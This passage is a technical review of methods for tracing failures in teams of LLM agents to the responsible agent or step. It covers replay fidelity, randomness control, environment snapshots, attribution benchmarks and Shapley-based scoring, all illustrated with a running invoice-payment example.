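Luan and colleagues then ran each failed task three more times from the start and replayed each failure three times up to the marked step. A language model judged that the same failure happened again in 67.97 percent of the re-runs and 80.78 percent of the replays. The failure recurred in all three attempts for 41 percent of cases with re-running and 52 percent with replay.

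The gain is modest partly because most replays had few recorded steps to restore. In 71 percent of cases, SymTrace reused only two or three recorded steps, and replay raised reproduction by about 10 points. With nine or more recorded steps, the gain was about 26 points. Events outside the team could also change the live part of a run. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had accepted in the original run.

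The researchers next compared ways of repairing the failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run from the start | 3 | 6.90% |
| Re-run after the team reviews its failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Re-run with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay, then intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay, then intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay, then intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

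The last method used fixed rules and a judge model to detect symptoms such as a broken constraint or a repeated action, then gave the team an instruction suited to the symptom. The experiment changed the choice of step and the instruction together, so it can't separate their effects.

Among the methods that re-ran the whole task, plain repetition did best, and feedback about the failure did not help. Luan and colleagues therefore ask whether a successful re-run has repaired the cause of the failure or was only luckier. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They never obtained the weather records, but in one re-run they still gave the accepted answer, 30 percent, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns. Luck could also turn a success into a failure. When the researchers re-ran 54 successful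 runs three times each, 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

The invoice team has the same problem. With the writer that sometimes omits the unit, a fresh run succeeds 76 percent of the time without any repair. If a developer rewrote the payment agent's instructions and then saw one successful payment, that would be very weak evidence that the rewrite had helped.

A targeted repair can benefit from luck too, because everything after the intervention is a new attempt. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove this part of the effect with a control that they compare to a placebo. They restore the run to the step in question and let the agent continue five times from the corrected action and five times from its own original action. Writing $a_t$ for the original action at step $t$ and $a'$ for the correction, the score is

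$$\text{repair}(t, a') = \text{success rate after } a' - \text{success rate after } a_t$$

In the invoice team, replacing "48000" with "$480.00" gives a score of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Canale and Soulis ran their tests in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before each intervention, their program repeated the recorded actions and checked that every result matched the original byte for byte. They also discarded failures where continuing from the agent's original action succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. In the 62 failures they kept, these continuations succeeded 3.5 percent of the time on average, so luck could explain very little of a large score.

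### Files, databases and payments

Replaying a recorded tool result gives the agents the same information as before, but it does not repeat the tool's effect on the outside world. Luan and colleagues note that replaying a stored confirmation does not recreate the object that the tool wrote. For example, the invoice team might receive a replayed confirmation that a database had saved an invoice, although the test database contained no such record. An agent working live after that point would look for the invoice and not find it, a failure that did not occur in the original run.

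One remedy is to repeat the recorded actions. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) studied single agents that fix software bugs by typing commands. For each replay, the program started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment) and ran the recorded commands again. Their return codes, which signal success or an error, matched the originals for all but one of 11,702 commands. Matching codes are good evidence of a faithful replay but don't prove it, since a command can succeed both times and still leave a different file behind.

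Gonuguntla then continued each run with a different model, starting 30 or 70 percent of the way through. After the early switches, the agents followed the recorded actions for only 3 to 8 percent of the remaining steps on average, so the rest of the old log was a poor guide to what the new model would do. A method that predicted the results from each model's earlier complete runs missed all three successes and predicted two that didn't happen.

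Gonuguntla also continued each run with the same model at a temperature of 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely token. One model still departed from its original actions in 90 to 96 percent of these controls, and the other in about half. The two models used different compressed number formats, which may explain the difference. Without such a control, a developer who changed a message could not tell whether that change caused any difference in the team's behavior.

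Saving a snapshot of the environment avoids repeating every command, but the snapshot has to be complete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that an agent's working environment includes the memory of running programs as well as files. If a developer restores only the files, a program might still hold in memory an invoice that no longer exists on disk. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that restores local and remote state together and updates the agent's context to match.

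*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the environment can matter. It tests a system that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it gets stuck. On 82 engineering tasks, agents succeeded 87.8 percent of the time when the system restored both their context and their files, 65.9 percent when it restored only the files, and 43.9 percent when it restored only the context. The experiment measured how well agents recover rather than how accurately a replay assigns blame, but files left over from an abandoned attempt would also distort a counterfactual replay.

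Some effects lie beyond any snapshot. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. As *Revisable by Design* (2026) puts the general point, a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier state, but it can only partly do the same for the world. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- a full record of the earlier state exists
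- whoever acted can write that state back without another person's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change

A completed payment fails the last condition, because the bank and the recipient have both acted on it. A refund compensates for the payment but does not restore the earlier state. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry of 536 agent tools, 115 are in the least reversible class. They also found that restoring a file from a snapshot can erase a colleague's later edits, so replaying a run in a separate copy is safer.

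For the invoice team, that copy would need a simulated bank. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that restarting an agent can duplicate irreversible actions. A replay connected to the real bank could pay the telephone provider again. With a simulated bank, however, the replay's results would depend on how well the simulation matched the real one. If the real bank would have held a $48,000 transfer for review, a simulation that approved every transfer would make the writer's message look more harmful than it was.

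A system can also delay the irreversible step. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that keeps outward-facing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. A developer or a checking agent could then test a different message before any money is sent.

### Using the same luck twice

A run may also depend on random events outside the language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with simulated tools that failed at random 5 or 20 percent of the time. They took snapshots of 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. This happened because the original run had already used part of its random number sequence, while the copies started from the beginning. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference.

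A developer who only compared the replays with each other would have missed this error. Checking the final result would not have revealed it either, because the fixed program standing in for the language model retried failed tools and always ended with the same grade.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They compared the printed output, database changes and test results with those from the original runs. With the settings reconstructed from the original runs, 42 of the 71 matched. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched.

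Most of the mismatches were in printed text about when login tokens expired. When the comparison ignored printed text, the two counts rose to 66 and 70. But copies that passed every check could still behave differently afterward. In one case, two copies with identical database contents wrote different records in response to the same password-reset request, because their random number generators were at different positions.

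The language model's own choices are random as well, and *Same Luck, Different Choice* shows how a real run and an imagined one can share them. The twin-world method picks each token by adding a random number to the score of every candidate and taking the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_{v}\left[\frac{\ell(v)}{\tau} + \xi(v)\right]$$

Here $\ell(v)$ is the model's score for candidate $v$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\xi(v)$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly its usual probability. Fixing the random numbers determines the whole run, provided the tools always return the same output for the same input. To create the twin, the program changes one decision and reuses the original random numbers for every later turn.

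The method labels each number by turn, line and position within the line, so the two runs realign at the next line or turn even when a replacement message differs in length from the original. If the program used the numbers in order, one extra token in the replacement message would shift all the later numbers.

Let $D$ be the difference in reward between the two runs. Sharing the random numbers leaves the average of $D$ unchanged and reduces its variance:

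$$\mathrm{Var}(D_{\text{shared}}) = (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(D_{\text{independent}})$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the two runs' luck matches. If a team succeeds half the time after either of two messages, independent runs give $D$ a variance of 0.5. With $\rho$ at 0.57, the average in the experiments, the variance falls to about 0.22. A developer would then need 43 pairs of runs to get the precision of 100 independent pairs.

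The researchers tested the method on a single agent that answers questions with a search tool. They compared its scores for 1,036 decisions with reference values based on 128 continuations each. Among decisions that made a noticeable difference, 21.7 percent of scores had the wrong sign with independent continuations, compared with 6.9 percent with shared random numbers. The correlation in chance variation between runs was highest for decisions with little effect ($\rho = 0.72$) and lowest for those with the largest effects ($\rho = 0.21$). For diagnosis, sharing random numbers should therefore mainly help to avoid blaming messages that did no harm.

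Sharing random numbers between the original run and its replay can also show how a single failed run would have gone after a change, because the later random draws stay the same. But the answer depends partly on how the program assigns the numbers. Different ways of assigning them give the same average effect but can imply different outcomes for one run. The original run must also have used known random numbers, which hosted models may not allow. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that some leading models don't even let users set the temperature. A local model did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

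### What a team would have to log

Most of this information is impossible to recover after a failure, so a team has to record it while the agents work.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The task, starting state, program version and settings | The replay may run a different team |
| Every model and tool call, with its full input and output, in order | The agents may read something different before the changed step |
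| Files, program memory and databases at each restore point | Later agents may find records missing or left over |
| Which actions reached outside systems | A replay may repeat a payment or a message |
| Random seeds and the current position in each random sequence | The replay may have different luck |
| The model's internal state, or the use of batch-invariant kernels | Rounding may change close choices |

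Before changing anything, the developer should also test the log by replaying the run unedited and comparing it with the original. An exact replay should match the original step by step. For an inexact replay, the developer can run several unedited continuations and check that they succeed about as often as the live team does from the same point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish such agreement rates alongside any claim about what caused a failure.

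Even a careful log may be incomplete when another company hosts the model. Luan and colleagues recorded the model's public name and temperature, but they could not confirm which version the provider was running. If the provider updates the model without changing its name, a later replay will test a different agent.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk because they copy everything the agents read. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a recording tool that removes secrets and personal data before saving anything. For the invoice team, this removal could make a failure impossible to replay. If the tool had removed the account numbers, the account picker would not receive the input that led it to choose the wrong account.

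## Tests of counterfactual attribution on failed agent runs

A faithful replay can show what a different message would have led to, but researchers can check whether the resulting blame falls on the right agent only on failed runs whose cause they already know. Zhang and colleagues published the first widely used set of such runs, Who&When, which consists of the 184 annotated failures mentioned earlier, from 127 teams. A program assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The teams were answering questions that required web searches, files and reasoning. A method under test reads a log and names one agent and one step to blame.

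Language models were at first poor at identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. In the tests published with the benchmark in 2025, the highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step. On the long Magentic-One logs, the best method found the right step 8.77 percent of the time.

### The best results in 2026

Several newer methods first turn the log into a graph that links each message to the later ones that used it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which uses such a graph to follow an error from message to message and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which divides the task into subtasks and compares each one's result with a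 description of what it should have produced. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from visible mistakes and looks for the correction that would bring the final answer closest to the right one. The table shows the percentage of Who&When labels that each method matched.

| Method | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
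| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| DCFA, best of six models | not reported | 24.1 | not reported | 53.2 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because DCFA received the correct answer to each question and EMFA did not. When Liao and colleagues compared methods without giving any of them the answers, CHIEF's step accuracy on the assembled teams was only 45.6 percent. CHIEF also retrieves worked solutions from the two question sets that Who&When draws on, and a developer with a new kind of task would not have such solutions. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the hand-built team is two logs out of 58.

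Newer models alone do not solve the problem. *ReCast* (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, found the right step in 17 to 32 percent of cases when they judged the Who&When logs one step at a time. On the newer benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which has 220 failures with full inputs, the best method that only read the traces named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Even the best of these methods would send a developer to the wrong step in about half of the short logs and two thirds of the long ones.

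### Imagined counterfactuals

EMFA, CHIEF and DCFA all use the word "counterfactual", but none of them re-runs the team. In EMFA, a language model judges whether repairing a suspect step would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues point out that this is consistent with how the Who&When labels were made, since the experts also relied on their judgment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model put a single paper in the category of those that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other put three there.

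DCFA turns its imagined counterfactual into a number. A language model writes a corrected version of the whole log. For each step $i$, the method joins the corrected steps up to $i$ to the original steps after it, and a model predicts the final answer. If $S_i$ is the similarity in meaning between that prediction and the correct answer, the score for step $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}$$

The Shapley value averages differences like these over every order of correction, while DCFA uses only the order of the log. If the amount reader goes first in the overdetermined failure, correcting the amount leaves the payment wrong. Correcting the account as well fixes the payment, so the account picker gets all the blame. In the joint failure, correcting checker A is enough to fix the outcome, so A gets all the blame.

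Like COMA, DCFA also wrongly holds later actions fixed. If the method changes "48000" to "$480.00" but leaves the recorded transfer of $48,000 in the log, the payment is still wrong, so the method doesn't blame the writer. The model that predicts the outcome might detect the contradiction, but the method doesn't require it to.

Shortcuts can also score well on benchmarks based on labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. The failures in their own data came from single agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label for such a failure goes near the end of the run.

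They then used replay to look for the first action after which even correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action, and on failures of this kind the last-step rule did little better than chance. In the other 530, the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark provides a working copy of the team with each trace, so reading a trace can be compared directly with re-running it. One method read the trace, listed suspect steps, and then re-ran the team from those steps with changes. The re-runs raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, which means that six more of the 220 failures were traced to the right step. Seeing the agents' inputs and the team's configuration helped far more, raising the accuracy of the reading method from 17 to 30 percent. The re-runs may have been too short to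 help much. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the re-runs covered only three steps after the change, which will often be too few to show whether the task would have succeeded.

### Redrawing one step

Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, which cites COMA as a forerunner, runs the counterfactual through to an outcome. The program keeps every step before step $k$ as recorded, has the agent choose step $k$ again from the same input, and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate, which Shah compares with the observed failure. The program can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model. Shah bases blame on having the agent choose again, which doesn't require anyone to specify the right action.

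The problem is that the agent also redraws all the later steps. Suppose the invoice team has an extra first step, an acknowledgment that doesn't affect the payment. As before, the writer omits the unit in 30 percent of messages, and the payment agent then guesses it correctly one time in five. In the failed run, the writer sent "48000" and the payment agent sent $48,000.

| Step redrawn, along with everything after it | New failure rate | Apparent effect |
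|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Writer's message | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Transfer | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The acknowledgment looks as harmful as the writer's message, because resampling it gives the writer another chance to include the unit. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which is the last point at which resampling would clearly help. This resembles the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which places blame where failure became inevitable. In a synthetic three-step run, Shah's rule picked the middle step, where Shah had planted the pivotal decision.

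For the invoice team, however, the result depends on the number of re-runs. If 8 of 10 re-runs from the transfer fail, a 95 percent bootstrap interval for the effect includes zero, so the rule assigns blame to the writer. If 40 of 50 fail, the interval excludes zero, so the rule assigns blame to the payment agent. The failure rate is 80 percent in both cases, but the estimate is more precise with 50 re-runs.

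Comparing neighboring rows of the table avoids this problem. The expected reward is 0.76 before the acknowledgment, 0.76 before the writer's message, 0.2 before the transfer and 0 at the end. The three steps therefore changed it by 0, −0.56 and −0.2, which are the turn-by-turn scores that COSAC estimates for training. A developer who had already done Shah's re-runs could calculate these scores without running anything more.

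Shah uses the Shapley value for failures that require two errors. The value of a group of steps is the failure rate when those steps stay as recorded and the agent redraws the rest. In the test, a run failed only if two specific steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third. The exact total was 0.91, so each of the two steps should have received 0.455. That total implies that each of them went wrong 30 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If the steps were independent, redrawing them one at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to far more than the total.

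Both tests used small artificial models with a known causal structure, so they check Shah's arithmetic and sampling but not how well the method diagnoses real failures. The method covers a single stream of decisions, and Shah's demonstration used one customer-support agent with simulated tools. It would have to be extended to handle a team working in parallel. Redrawing, like COMA, also misses errors that an agent always makes.

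### Editing a message and running on

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected errors by editing them and rerunning the team. A language model divides the log of a failed run into trials, each of which begins with a new plan. For each trial, it names a suspect step and writes an edit, either a revised plan or a clearer instruction from one agent to another. The program restores the run to that step, inserts the edit and lets the team continue to the end, three times.

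A suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the team carried out the edit in at least two runs, the suspicion is partly validated if those runs got noticeably closer to the answer and refuted if they got no closer. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Source of the failures | Edited trials | Successful runs | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
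|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus math problems | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Refutations are useful because a log reader would never discover them. In one case, the language model blamed a web-browsing agent for not finding a file that the agent had already opened. The agent team followed the edited instruction to open the file and failed again.

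Many cases were inconclusive because the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files, and no instruction could change that. After Ma and colleagues fixed both problems, DoVer repaired three of the inconclusive cases.

The repair rates are harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues did not report what happened when the same runs continued from the same points without an edit. They did compare DoVer with two methods that reconsider the final answer, neither of which repaired any of 26 failures. The missing comparison matters most for the math problems, where the agent team had failed on only 214 of 2,400 and might often have succeeded on a second attempt. If an unedited run had a 30 percent chance of success, a useless edit would be "validated" 22 percent of the time.

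*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a scoring rule that is even more vulnerable to luck. A language model proposes several corrections for a step, and the program re-executes the later steps after each one. The step scores 1 if any correction leads to success. If each re-run had a 20 percent chance of succeeding anyway, a harmless step with five corrections would score 1 about 67 percent of the time.

Canale and Soulis removed this effect with the placebo control described earlier, in which the agent continues from its own original action. They asked 13 language models to diagnose the same 62 failures and replace one action in each. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all 13 models failed to fix the same five failures. When the researchers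 made a strong model always intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the last-step shortcut does not work here.

This is the best evidence so far that replay can test a diagnosis, though the failures came from single agents rather than teams. The score also credits any repair that works, even if the error began elsewhere. For example, replacing the $48,000 transfer with $480 would get the maximum score, but the developer might never learn that the writer had left out the unit.

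### Extreme events in simulated societies

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, used the Shapley value to explain events such as soaring inflation and market crashes. The events occurred in simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network, all with language-model agents. The method scored each agent's every action by how much it contributed to the rising risk of the event.

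The program calculates the scores by keeping some of the recorded actions, replacing the others with safe actions that experts chose, and letting the simulation's rules determine what follows. The default action is therefore what experts judged each agent should have done. This method can assign blame to an agent that always behaves dangerously, which COMA and *Causal Agent Replay* would not do.

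However, every action in these counterfactual runs is either recorded or supplied by an expert, so no agent reacts to a change. If one trader's sale had frightened another into selling, the second would still sell in a run where the first did not, and the first would get no credit or blame for the second's sale.

An exact calculation has to consider every subset of actions, and four agents acting over five time steps produce 20 actions and about a million subsets. Tang and colleagues calculated the exact scores at this size and compared them with estimates from random samples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. With 10 samples, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and simulation. With 1,000 samples, it was at least 0.99, so sampling adds little error at this size. The comparison doesn't test whether the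 experts chose sensible safe actions.

In all three simulations, a few agents typically accounted for most of the risk. An index of this concentration averaged 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, depending on the model, and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. The timing of the risk differed more between simulations. In the economy, most of it had usually built up long before the event. In the social network and the market, it mostly appeared just before, so there would have been little warning of a market crash.

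### When the right answer is disputed

Accuracy on Who&When is measured against labels that may be wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 labels and judged 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine cases the agents had tried several plans, each with its own error, and in five it was unclear which of two cooperating agents was responsible. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 matched 53 percent of the labels they considered certain and 7 percent of the uncertain ones, so part of the low accuracy comes from the labels.

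*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) drops the assumption that each failure has a single correct attribution. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to the failure in 289 logs. They disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the team to search the web first blames a different step from one who thinks it could reasonably start by writing code. The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks the steps in each log by the share of experts who marked them.

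According to In and colleagues, language models sampled several times reproduce much of this range of opinion. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at the task than they are. They may be right, but agreement with experts is weaker evidence than a successful repair, because all three experts could mark a step whose correction would not have saved the run. For each marked step, the expert also wrote down what the agent should have done, so a developer with a replayable copy of the team could run a better test by inserting that action and seeing what happens.

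When errors combine, people who agree on every fact still need a rule for choosing whom to blame. In the Who&When definition, correcting an error also means that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Without that clause, no single error in the overdetermined failure would be decisive.

Wang and colleagues give DCFA a rule for failures that no single correction can fix. It blames the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In their example, a team had to find a missing character in a short program. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on, and an assistant invented an answer. DCFA blamed the assistant because correcting its step brought the predicted answer closest to the right one. The rule needs a measure of partial success, so it cannot choose between two steps when a payment is simply right or wrong and correcting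 either step alone doesn't help.

*POIROT* (2026) introduces BLAME, a benchmark that avoids the choice. It injects faults into agent teams for clinical rehabilitation and financial trading, and an answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the set of faulty agents. The table applies these rules to two of the failed payments, assuming that checker A and the amount reader act first.

| Rule | Joint failure | Overdetermined failure |
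|---|---|---|
| Who&When: earliest error whose correction saves the run, with later steps also put right | Checker A | Amount reader |
| The same rule, with later errors left in place | Checker A | Nobody |
| DCFA: correction that reduces the failure most, earliest if tied | Checker A | No answer |
| *Causal Agent Replay*: latest step where choosing again clearly helps | Checker B | Amount reader |
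| BLAME: every faulty agent | Both checkers | Both agents |

A method could therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on another without being wrong about what happened. Wang and colleagues intend DCFA to aid human analysis and warn against using it to hold anyone accountable automatically.

Planting errors makes the labels less open to dispute. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. It has 12,326 labels, and its creators built it by replaying each run up to a chosen point and injecting one error. But planted errors can be unlike natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a benchmark that mixes the two. A classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on the whole benchmark, but it did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors and worse on natural ones, so a different mixture would have broken the tie. A benchmark with one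 planted error per run also leaves out the failures in which difference rewards, COMA and the Shapley value disagree most.

### No direct test of the training methods

No published study appears to use difference rewards, COMA or value decomposition to assign blame in failed runs of language-model teams and check the results against known causes. The closest work tests related calculations. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates the expected rewards that turn-by-turn credit requires, but its validation is synthetic. Tang and colleagues use a hand-picked default, as difference rewards do, to explain events that had no known culprit. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, groups the training method C3 with debugging methods such as CausalFlow. The grouping is reasonable, but C3's success in training does not show that it can find faults.

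Who&When could not easily support such a study. It has only one log from each of its 126 assembled teams, which is too little data to fit a value decomposition or train a critic for any of them. The logs also lack the information needed for replay, and Ma and colleagues had to produce new failures before they could test DoVer.

The 220 failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* are more promising, because they come with runnable teams. A researcher could redraw each message, calculate C3's scores and difference rewards with several defaults, and count how often the most blamed agent is the labeled one. The baselines would be random choice, the last-step rule and a language model that reads the trace. The labels follow the inevitability rule, which should favor turn-by-turn scores over difference rewards. For a fair comparison, the researcher would also need to insert a correction at each blamed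 step and measure how often the team then succeeds.

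## Failures that lie in the connection between agents

Qi and colleagues define failure attribution as a function that returns one agent and one step, and they object that most methods assume a single cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen and colleagues also allow blame to fall on planning, orchestration and tool-use modules, which they count as components. But in their definition exactly one component acts at each step, and a message format or a shared folder never acts. If the format is at fault, the blame has to fall on an agent that used it.

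### The message format as a third component

In the mismatch failure, the writer's "48000" reached the payment agent as free text. If a developer replaced free text with a form that requires a unit beside every amount, a program would convert the amount and the payment agent would receive "$480.00". The team reward would then be 1 for all four combinations of the agents' habits, compared with two of the four for free text.

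The table adds the format to the earlier calculation, with the form as its default action.

| Method | Agents' default | Writer | Payment agent | Message format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Dollars | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Difference reward | Cents | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley value | Dollars | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value | Cents | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Changing the default still swaps the agents' scores, but it doesn't change the format's score. The format's difference reward also remains −1 when the writer always writes amounts in cents and the payment agent always reads them as dollars, the case in which COMA gave both agents 0.

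The format's score also depends on a default, since the developer chose the form as the alternative. That choice is easier to defend than choosing between cents and dollars, because the form works no matter what the agents do.

### Giving the pair its own score

A developer could instead keep the list of agents and score each pair separately. *Det-MASO* (2026) does this for a team of agents that generate signals for an investment portfolio. After training, it calculates the Shapley Interaction Index for every two agents $i$ and $j$:

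$$I(i,j) = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the result with only the agents in $S$. A positive index means that, on average, the two agents add more together than separately. *MACIE* (2025) warns that scoring agents independently can be unfair when they interact strongly, but its remedy, the Shapley value, still divides the pair's effect between the agents.

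With only two agents, the index equals the interaction term, which is 0 for the mismatch failure when both agents default to the same unit, whether dollars or cents. The index would therefore miss the failure for which it seems most needed. Averaging the reward over all four joint actions works better. An agent's own effect is the average reward for its action minus the overall average, and the pair's effect is what remains of the reward after subtracting the overall average and both agents' own effects.

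| Failed run | Overall average | Each agent's own effect | Pair's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Overdetermined failure | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Mismatch failure | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The pair accounts for the whole shortfall only in the mismatch failure. The averages must give each action equal weight, because if the developer weighted actions by how often the agents chose them, and each agent always chose the same action, every effect would be 0.

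Some losses come from pairing two agents and persist across many tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested six pairs of different language models on 32 tasks, and on most tasks the pair did worse than its stronger member alone. If one model succeeds 80 percent of the time alone, the other 50 percent, and the two together 70 percent, their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.2, each 0.3 below that model's success rate alone. The developer would do best to use the stronger model by itself, but cannot tell this from either Shapley value.

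A pair score narrows the search to one connection but does not identify what to change there. *BLADE* (2026) gets more detail from the trace. It builds a graph of the handoffs between agents and records how each decision used earlier information and where an error may have entered, spread or been repaired. It treats these findings as evidence for a diagnosis and does not assign fixed blame to a handoff.

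### Changing the rule

Intervening on the connecting rule answers a more practical question, because the developer tests the repair itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, illustrates how such a repair might work. A contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary in plain text. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot sent a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, and the booking agent would stop and ask.

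The form helps here only because its designer thought to include those fields. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, argue that better protocols are often not enough, and *ToMAS* (2026) notes that agents can exchange messages successfully and still fail to combine what they know. A unit field would fix the invoice team's failure, but it wouldn't make a checker mention a contract clause that the form has no field for.

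Cemri and colleagues also changed the arrangement of ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The original team succeeded on 25.0 percent of tasks. New prompts raised this to 34.4 percent, and a new topology (a different pattern of who passes work to whom) raised it to 40.6 percent with the same language model. These are average effects over many tasks, so they show that the arrangement matters but not which failed runs it caused.

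Different arrangements of agents may also fail in characteristic ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting teams in which mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view, and a team working in sequence that became confident without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Both examples come from case studies, which can suggest a rule to test but can't establish how often the rule fails.

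The closest evidence for single runs comes from *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They collected 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, platforms where users build agent teams by connecting nodes. Some nodes are agents, while others route the work, retrieve documents or run code, and any node can be the root cause of a failure. A program that only analyzed the trace and configuration found the root cause in 46.3 percent of cases. When it also replaced each suspect node's output with a corrected one and re-ran the workflow, accuracy rose to 65.8 percent.

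That is a much larger gain than replay produced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, and it extends to nodes that aren't agents. But the program corrected a node's output and left the rule that produced it unchanged. Sending one invoice to the right agent shows that the routing mattered for that invoice. The developer still has to rewrite the condition in the routing node and check that other invoices go to the right place.

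Testing instruction components one at a time can also mislead. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five instruction components that surround a language model. It found 183 cases in which a component helped more when others were already present, so a developer who tested each one separately could discard a useful component. The interference between components also reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, so a component that helps one team may need retesting after a model upgrade.

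### When the next round brings the error back

When agents exchange several messages, correcting one message may achieve nothing. Suppose the writer has a $480 bill to pay. It requests a payment, the payment agent makes the payment and reports the amount, and the writer then requests any balance still owed. The writer always works in cents and the payment agent in dollars, and the payment agent's reports never include a unit.

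| | Recorded run | First message corrected | Unit required in every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's request | 48000 | $480.00 | $480.00 |
| Transfer | $48,000 | $480 | $480 |
| Payment agent's report | 48000 | 480 | $480.00 |
| Writer's next message | Settled | 47520 | Settled |
| Second transfer | None | $47,520 | None |
| Total paid | $48,000 | $48,000 | $480 |

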